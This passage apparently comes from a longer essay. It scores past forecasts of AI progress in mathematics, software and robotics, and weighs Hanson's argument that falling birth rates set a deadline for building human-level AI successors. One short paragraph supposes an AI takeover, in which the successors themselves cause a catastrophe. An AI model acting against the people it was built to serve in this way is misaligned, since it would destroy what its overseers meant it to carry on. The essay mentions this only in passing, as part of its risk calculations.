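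The list also gives 2010 as Moravec's prediction from 1988, but its source is a much later essay, and the blurb for *Mind Children*, his 1988 book, pointed to 2028. In the book, 2010 was the date for a supercomputer with as much processing power as a brain. Supercomputers had passed Moravec's figure by then, though they didn't think like people, so the prediction was right about hardware and is a miss only if 2010 is read as a date for human-like minds.

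Forecasts of when a computer would pass for a person in typed conversation have been both too early and too late. In 1950, Turing expected that by 2000 people would be unable to tell a computer's answers from a person's. Specialists at the 2009 AGI conference gave 2040 as their median date for a passed Turing test. They also gave a 10% chance of one by 2020, so they had considered a pass by 2025 possible. If the test that GPT-4.5 passed in March 2025 counts, Turing was 25 years too early and the specialists' median was 15 years too late.

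Some forecasts are impossible to score even after their deadline. On 29 November 2023, Elon Musk predicted that AI would surpass the smartest human's intelligence within three years. The three years ended nine days after the announcement that Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the best models still couldn't reliably load a dishwasher. Whether Musk was right depends on what "intelligence" includes.

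Because of predictions like Simon's, many people argue that AI has been over-hyped so often that today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. Muehlhauser (2016) examined this argument. AI researchers' 2023 forecasts for mathematics were decades too late, and anyone who applied the argument to them would have moved the dates even later.

### How to score a probability

A forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance by 2035 isn't refuted if it happens in 2026, or if it still hasn't happened in 2040. To score the forecast, pick a date and compare the probability given for that date with the outcome, counted as 1 if the event has happened and 0 if it hasn't. The Brier score is the square of the difference:

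(p − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by December 2027. It did, so the forecast scores (0.07 − 1)² ≈ 0.86. Even if 7% was the right probability, a score this bad would come up about one time in fourteen, so judging a forecaster's skill requires an average over many forecasts.

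People often compare forecast dates with events, which is misleading while most of the dates are still in the future. Suppose a researcher with perfect judgement gives each of ten tasks a 20% chance of being done within three years and a 50% chance within ten. After three years, about two tasks are done. Both were done before their 50% dates, and the other eight can't be late yet. Counting two tasks early and none late makes the researcher seem too cautious. Comparing two out of ten with the stated 20% correctly shows that the forecasts were as good as they could be.

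Most of the 50% dates in the 2023 survey of AI researchers fall after 2028. When scoring the survey before those dates pass, it is much easier to show that they were too late than that they were too early.

### Six tasks from the 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so a success in November 2026 means the task was feasible in late 2025. A task that no laboratory has done may still be feasible, since perhaps none has tried.

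The table gives the years by which the pooled forecast reached 50%. For the Putnam competition and laundry, the paper's text gives only an upper limit of ten years.

| Task | 50% year | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Done with human guidance, probably also without |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | Proofs yes, choosing the theorems unclear |
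| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | No |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2035 | Unclear |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2033 or earlier | Done |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2033 or earlier | Not at that speed |

**The open problem.** Grace and colleagues describe a machine that receives a list of long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solves one "without more input from humans". The Riemann hypothesis is on that list, but Alpöge guided Claude's work on it, so this proof doesn't meet the exact wording, though others might. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) also lists the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, among those solved with substantial help from AI. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.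 It would be surprising if people had guided the AI on all of them.

Even if human guidance disqualified all of these results, that wouldn't make the forecast accurate. A machine that first did the task alone in 2030 would still be twenty years ahead of the 50% date.

A differently worded forecast is easy to judge. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a median probability of 60% that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly qualifies.

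The researchers' date also moved further from the actual one. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' next survey, in December 2024, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. It happened less than two years after that survey. Part of the change from 2050 may come from a different way of summarising the answers.

**Publishable theorems.** The machine must prove theorems routinely and autonomously, and must also come up with them. Machines have solved hundreds of problems, enough to count as routine, and some of the solutions are clearly good enough for a top journal. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had considered one of OpenAI's October results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found a favourite technique of his own in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated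 problems, and called both solutions deeply creative. But mathematicians had already posed these problems, so the solutions show less about whether a machine can decide which theorems are worth proving.

**The Putnam competition** is a yearly mathematics contest for undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so the model's training data might have included solutions. That doubt no longer matters much, after a year in which AI solved problems that nobody had solved before.

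**Replicating a paper.** The machine receives a study from a leading conference and must replicate it without human help, to the standards of an annual reproducibility challenge. The wording doesn't make clear whether one success is enough or the machine must replicate most of the papers it is given. When OpenAI tested AI agents on 20 papers in April 2025, the best earned 21% of the available marks. Agents have become far better programmers since then, so that result is only a lower limit on what they can do now. A fair test now would pick papers at random and count any attempt that gets a hint from a person as a failure.

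To meet the laundry forecast, a robot must fold clothes as fast as the median shop employee. Robots have folded clothes in demonstrations for years, but today's most capable models still pause between movements. Wiring a house is much further off. The machine would have to do all the physical work from a one-sentence instruction and the information an electrician would get, and it would fail if an electrician had to correct a single circuit. Both forecasts could still prove right, or too early.

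The researchers were wrong about the order of the tasks as well as the pace. Their pooled dates put laundry slightly before the Putnam, but machines managed the Putnam first. They also put HLMI, machines that can do *every* task, in 2047, three years before the open problem. Machines solved the open problem this year, but they still can't do every task, and laundry is one they can't do.

### Todd's scoring of eighteen months

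In October 2026 Todd checked forecasts made since early 2025. Some came from Todd's March 2025 article about whether AGI would arrive by 2030. The more formal ones came from the LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025, so Todd could compare them with the answers of experts, superforecasters and the public.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
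| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

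Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel about both tests, so the typical forecast was even further off. Superforecasters and members of the public underestimated progress more than AI experts did. When company leaders say something will happen "in six months", Todd suggests expecting it in six to eighteen months.

The scenario *AI 2027* did well, although its pace was meant to be aggressive. Events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. It underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion.

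Todd gives two reasons for the errors. First, nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. Second, Todd misread how test scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a score can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

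Forecasters can also score ranges. Three of the five outcomes that Todd formally forecast fell inside Todd's ranges or seemed on course to, and the other two forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred. Five forecasts are too few to judge by. If the forecasts were independent, well-calibrated 80% ranges would contain three or fewer of the five outcomes about 26% of the time, and well-calibrated 90% ranges would do so about 8% of the time.

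In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for 90% ranges on questions about AI in 2027 and found a way to detect overconfidence before the answers are known. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so different that at most half of them could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. Answers to other questions showed the same overconfidence. Since people's ranges are too narrow for events two years away, their ranges for 2050 should probably be wider too.

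### Whether the questions favour one side

Todd didn't write the panel's questions, and the forecasters answered them before anyone knew the results, which rules out the crudest kind of cherry-picking. Three things still bias the comparison towards concluding that the forecasts were too slow.

Because a record score can only rise, Todd could show by October that a forecast for December was too low, but could not show that one was too high until the year ended. Todd's own revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out to be too high.

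The measures also overlap. The same improvements in models raise scores in mathematics, programming and METR's software tasks, and probably raise revenue too. Five forecasts that are all too low may therefore reflect one mistake. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters would have looked more accurate on a scorecard with more questions about the economy.

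The third influence is the choice of tasks. Only four of the 39 tasks in the researcher survey need a robot's body (wiring a house, folding laundry, assembling Lego and running a five-kilometre race), so a score for the whole list mostly measures software.

Other scorings show that the result depends heavily on what one counts. Epoch AI compared median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. These forecasters were also too low when they missed, but they were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, which Todd had badly underestimated. Todd's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than theirs for the end of 2025.

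Reviews of the years up to 2023 disagree even more. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged that, overall, the experts had got progress "just right". Planned Obsolescence concluded that language models had taken experts by surprise in 2022 and 2023. Both can be correct, because forecasts can be accurate on average across 32 varied milestones even if the few that concern language were reached much earlier than predicted.

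Among the thousands of people who make predictions about AI, a few will be right by luck. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics this year. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt may have had good reasons, but being right once doesn't show that he did.

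### From mathematics to robots, minds and brains

Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would advance in mathematics and software, so they may be underestimating progress in everything else. The best reason to think so is that the errors had a general cause. Todd expected a fast trend to slow towards an older one, and people who forecast robots or brain scanning may do the same. Even specialists who expected rapid progress have been surprised, as the AI Futures Project was in November by the speed-up at Anthropic.

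AI that is good at research can also contribute directly, by working on robot control or on tracing neurons. And some late dates for HLMI may have rested on the belief that mathematics would be among the last things AI mastered. In the 2023 survey, the four tasks with the latest predicted dates were wiring a house and three research tasks: solving the open mathematics problem, proving publishable theorems and writing a machine-learning paper (2042). Someone who put HLMI in the late 2040s because of mathematics should now choose an earlier date, but this reason doesn't apply to someone who chose that date because of electricians' work.

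The case against rests on the order of events. If researchers had overestimated the time needed for every task equally, AI would have mastered laundry before the Putnam mathematics competition, as they expected. The actual order fits better with AI being unusually good at mathematics and programming. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from each one. A robot practising housework can't repeat attempts as quickly, because someone has to clean up when it drops a plate.

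Forecasts of physical work have often been too early. Simon's twenty-year forecast covered all work, including physical work, and Lee thought six years ago that delivery robots would soon be everywhere. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks from 2016 and 2023 and found that researchers had moved 15 of the dates later. Not all of those tasks were physical, but the record shows that researchers do not always underestimate how fast progress will be.

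A rough calculation shows how far the mathematics should move a date for robots. Suppose that in 2023 you gave a 50% chance that forecasters had no particular bias, 20% that they were too slow about everything, and 30% that they were too slow only about mathematics and software. Suppose also that this year's surprises had a 10% chance of happening under the first view and 80% under each of the other two. Multiplying and rescaling gives:

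| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No particular bias | 50% | 11% |
| Too slow about everything | 20% | 36% |
| Too slow only about mathematics and software | 30% | 53% |

The evidence counts strongly against the first view but doesn't help choose between the other two, which predicted it equally well. If robots are 20 years away under the first and third views and 10 years away under the second, the average wait falls from 18 years to about 16.4. On these figures, the surprises justify moving the date earlier by less than two years. Someone who thinks AI researchers will soon redesign robots should make a larger change, but because of that claim about research, not the forecasters' record.

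Nobody has scored a forecast of machine consciousness, so there is no known bias to correct. Faster progress doesn't raise the ceiling set by doubts about whether computers can have experiences. If a forecaster puts that ceiling at 40% and raises the chance of a suitable system by 2040 from 30% to 50%, their estimate for a conscious system by then should rise from 12% to 20%.

Brain emulation falls between the two. The steps that AI can speed up most, such as tracing neurons, could come sooner than people expected. Forecasters can check predictions of scanning speed every year against the record of how fast microscopes have scanned.

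The four robot tasks in the survey test forecasts about physical work better than any number of results in mathematics. Suppose machines have an 80% chance of completing these tasks well ahead of the forecast dates if forecasters' dates are too late for everything, and a 10% chance otherwise. If machines did complete them that early, the probability of a general bias would rise from 36% to 82%, which would justify a much earlier date for robots.

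## Setting the time needed against the time available

The time humanity needs to produce successors has to be compared with the time it has. Producing them by 2110 could be early enough or far too late, depending on what might stop the work before then.

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Robin Hanson calculates a deadline from falling birth rates. He argues that the world innovates at a rate roughly proportional to the size of its economy, and that firms and governments have long tried to raise the rate locally without much success. He expects world population to peak in about thirty years and then shrink, along with the economy and most innovation. Innovation might not restart for many centuries. Cheap enough human-level AI would prevent the pause, because machines could replace the missing workers, but someone has to build it before the decline goes too far.

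Hanson gives further reasons in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*. A shrinking economy loses the savings of large-scale production. Its workers are older and support more retired people, and its firms keep patching complex systems they would once have replaced.

### How much innovation is left

Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every D years until the peak, and afterwards halves every H years for ever. Set its size at the peak to 1. After t years of decline its size is 2^(−t/H), so its output over the whole future adds up to H ÷ ln 2. If it had kept growing, its output over the next T years would have been (D ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1). The two totals are equal when

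T = D log₂(1 + H/D)

All the innovation that an endless decline would ever produce therefore equals T more years of ordinary growth.

Hanson sets D at 23.9 years, the average doubling time since 1980. If women have 1.48 children each and a generation lasts 30 years, population halves every 60 years and T is about 43 years. Adding the 30 years before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation, which takes the world to about 2097. The table adds two other halving times and the 2023 survey's chances of HLMI and FAOL by each date, linearly interpolated between the years Adamczewski gives for 20%, 50% and 80%.

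| Halving time | Years' worth of innovation left | Date | HLMI by then | FAOL by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 58 | 2082 | ≈67% | ≈36% |
| 60 years | 73 | 2097 | ≈74% | ≈43% |
| 120 years | 92 | 2116 | Just over 80% | ≈50% |

Hanson pairs the 120-year halving time with a fertility of 1.68 children per woman. His other two cases imply that a fertility of 2.1 keeps a population stable, and on that basis 1.68 gives a halving time of about 93 years and a date near 2109. He notes that all these figures are slightly too generous, because a real economy would slow before it peaked.

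### What 2097 means

In this calculation, 2097 stands for the level of technology that steady growth would have reached by that year. With a halving time of 60 years, the world in 2097 would have only the technology that steady growth would have produced by about 2078. A machine that steady growth would have delivered in 2080 would arrive around 2105, one due in 2090 would arrive around 2170, and one due in 2100 would never arrive unless growth restarted.

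The chance that AI arrives by the deadline is about 74% if it is defined as machines that can do every task (HLMI), but only a little over 40% if defined as machines that can do every occupation (FAOL).

The HLMI figure is easier to use. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to the HLMI question to assume undisrupted science, and a collapse in innovation would presumably count as disruption. Their dates therefore describe roughly the steadily growing world in which Hanson counts his years. On that reading, 74% is the chance that HLMI arrives at all before innovation runs out. The chance that it arrives by the calendar year 2097 is the survey's figure for 2078, about 65%. Respondents to the FAOL question received no such instruction. Some may already have given later dates because they expected disruption, and applying Hanson's deadline to their answers would count the disruption twice.

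Neither event is quite what Hanson's argument requires. The machines have to be at work, whereas the survey asked only when they would be feasible. But the argument requires much less than full automation. If population halves in 60 years, machines that do as much work as the missing half would keep the total amount of labour constant.

The survey is also three years old. It gave HLMI about a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, and ruling that out lowers the 74% to 71%. News since 2023 probably justifies raising the figure by more than that. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a sharp change of mood this year, but also disagreements that the new evidence hasn't settled.

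### Hanson's own date for AGI

Hanson, answering a magazine's question in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, gave a median of roughly 2150 for AI that matches or exceeds most people in every intellectual domain. If he meant 2150 at past rates of growth, his median falls 53 years after the point when, according to his other essay, the remaining innovation would run out, and he would have to conclude that human-level AI will probably not arrive before the pause.

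He gave two main reasons for such a late date. First, impressive demonstrations persuaded him in 1983 to leave graduate school for AI research, but he later concluded that similar ones had appeared every decade since 1950 without human-level AI following. Second, AI's share of the world's income was very low and had been rising very slowly, and he would start to worry about AI displacing people only once that share was high.

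Both reasons were stronger when Hanson wrote, with GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E in the news. Today's models are more than demonstrations, since customers pay for them to do real work. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. That is only about a thousandth of the world economy, but it has grown quickly. By Hanson's measure, AI is still far from replacing human labour, but the measure no longer supports a wait of more than a century.

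### Whether fewer people means less innovation

*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) gives the formal model behind this kind of argument. In its simplest version, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to population. If income per person is growing by 1% a year when population starts to fall by 1% a year, income per person levels off at about 2.7 times its starting value, which is where 100 more years of growth at the original rate would have taken it.

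Jones also models a world in which ideas get harder to find. Income then levels off only 60–90% above its starting value, equivalent to 47–64 years of growth. Hanson's formula gives 47 years for the same rate of population decline. The choice between these models can therefore move the deadline by about fifty years, more than the whole range in the table above.

The economy may also keep growing after population peaks. If income per person is rising by 2% a year when population starts to fall by 1% a year, total output would keep rising for 69 years in the simplest version of Jones's model, but for only about 13 if ideas get harder to find as fast as he estimates. Hanson accepts that population and the economy may peak at different times, but his calculation assumes they coincide.

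In Hanson's model, the amount of innovation shrinks so steadily each year that the total over all future years is limited, and AI that needs more than that total would never arrive. One of his readers objected that innovation would slow down without stopping, since the people who remain would still have ideas. This is true of any particular year, but it doesn't remove the limit on the total.

Another reader thought that innovation had historically caused population growth more than the reverse, and that better institutions could produce more innovation even with a tenth of today's population. Hanson replied that attempts to promote innovation have a poor record. The reader still has a point, because the number of researchers depends on the share of people who do research as well as on population. Doubling that share would make up for one halving of the population, or 60 years of decline in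 Hanson's middle case.

AI is the most serious difficulty for the argument. Jones says that the paper's results are not a forecast and could fail to come true if the death rate falls close to zero, if groups that have many children spread, or if AI helps to produce ideas. AI could do this long before it reached human level. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic covers only one company and one kind of research, but if other fields see anything similar in the next thirty years, the size of the population will matter much less by the time it peaks.

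AI could change birth rates too. Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, argues that nobody can forecast fertility beyond the point where AI dominates the economy. People with robots to do their work might have even fewer children, or might make large families the centre of their lives. Sumner also points out that past expectations about births have been badly wrong. China's birth rate plunged before the one-child policy began in 1980, then rose, and did not return to its 1980 level until 1993.

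### Allowing for several possible deadlines

Nobody knows which deadline will apply, so an estimator should give each possible one a probability:

P(in time) = sum over all deadlines d of P(the deadline is d) × P(arrival by d)

The survey gives HLMI about an 18% chance of arriving by 2030 and just over 80% by 2116. If the deadline is equally likely to be either year, the chance that HLMI arrives in time is the average of the two, about 50%. Using only the average deadline, 2073, would give 62%. If there may never be a deadline, the calculation also includes the probability of no deadline multiplied by the probability that successors ever arrive.

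P(arrival by d) has to be estimated for a world in which d is the deadline. An epidemic that would end humanity in 2060 would also kill researchers and close factories before then, so the chance of arrival by 2060 would be lower than in an ordinary forecast.

This calculation needs the whole probability curve, not just a central estimate. The median and averaged curves for the three experts with waits of 5, 20 and 200 years both reach 50% at year 20. But if the deadline is 66 years away, the chance of missing it is 10% on the median curve and about 30% on the averaged curve. If the deadline is five years away, the chance of meeting it is higher on the averaged curve, at 23% against 16%.

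### Threats that leave time and threats that do not

How much time a threat leaves depends on how early people see it coming and on what keeps working in the meantime. Population decline leaves the most time. A population of ten billion that halved every 60 years would take about 800 years to fall to a million. Innovation would fade long before people disappeared, so Hanson's deadline comes centuries before extinction.

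The slow threats that Lavazza and Vilaça had in mind leave less time. Irreversible climate change might leave decades, though it could damage the power stations and supply chains that the machines would need. A series of incurable viruses might leave only a few years, with fewer and fewer people to do the work. That might be long enough to finish successors that were nearly ready, but probably not to develop them from scratch.

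A nuclear war would leave no time to build successors, so they would help only if they already existed, could run without people and survived the war. The relevant date is therefore when AI becomes self-sufficient, and the risk builds up every year until then. Suppose, for illustration, that such a war has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. If self-sufficient AI is 10 years away, it has a 95% chance of arriving first (0.995^10). If it is 50 years away, which is Lee's median, the chance is 78%.

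An AI takeover doesn't fit this scheme, because the successors would themselves cause the catastrophe. A takeover would count as successors arriving in time unless the definition of a successor excludes machines that destroy what they were meant to carry on.

### Deliberate delay

If AI development pauses for k years, the chance of arrival by year d falls to what it would have been for year d − k without the pause. On the survey's figures, a ten-year pause lowers the chance of HLMI by 2097 from about 74% to 69%, and the chance of FAOL from about 43% to 38%.

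Hanson warns that deliberately slowing AI makes his deadline harder to meet. In his model, a pause could delay a machine's arrival by much longer than the pause itself. For example, a pause that moved a machine from the technology of 2080 to that of 2090 would delay its arrival from 2105 to around 2170.

But a pause can also make a catastrophe less likely, if people use the time to make AI safer. Suppose AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ends the project. The chance of getting successors in time is then 0.85 × 74%, or about 63%. If a ten-year pause cut the risk to 5%, the chance would rise to 0.95 × 69%, or about 66%. On these figures, the pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk to below about 9%.

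How much a pause lowers the chance that successors arrive in time also depends on how quickly the probability of arrival is rising just before the deadline. For someone who is almost certain that successors will arrive by 2050, a ten-year pause barely lowers that chance if the deadline is 2097. A sudden threat, however, could come during the pause. At a risk of 0.5% a year, ten extra years of waiting carry about a 5% chance of catastrophe, however early the successors would otherwise have arrived.
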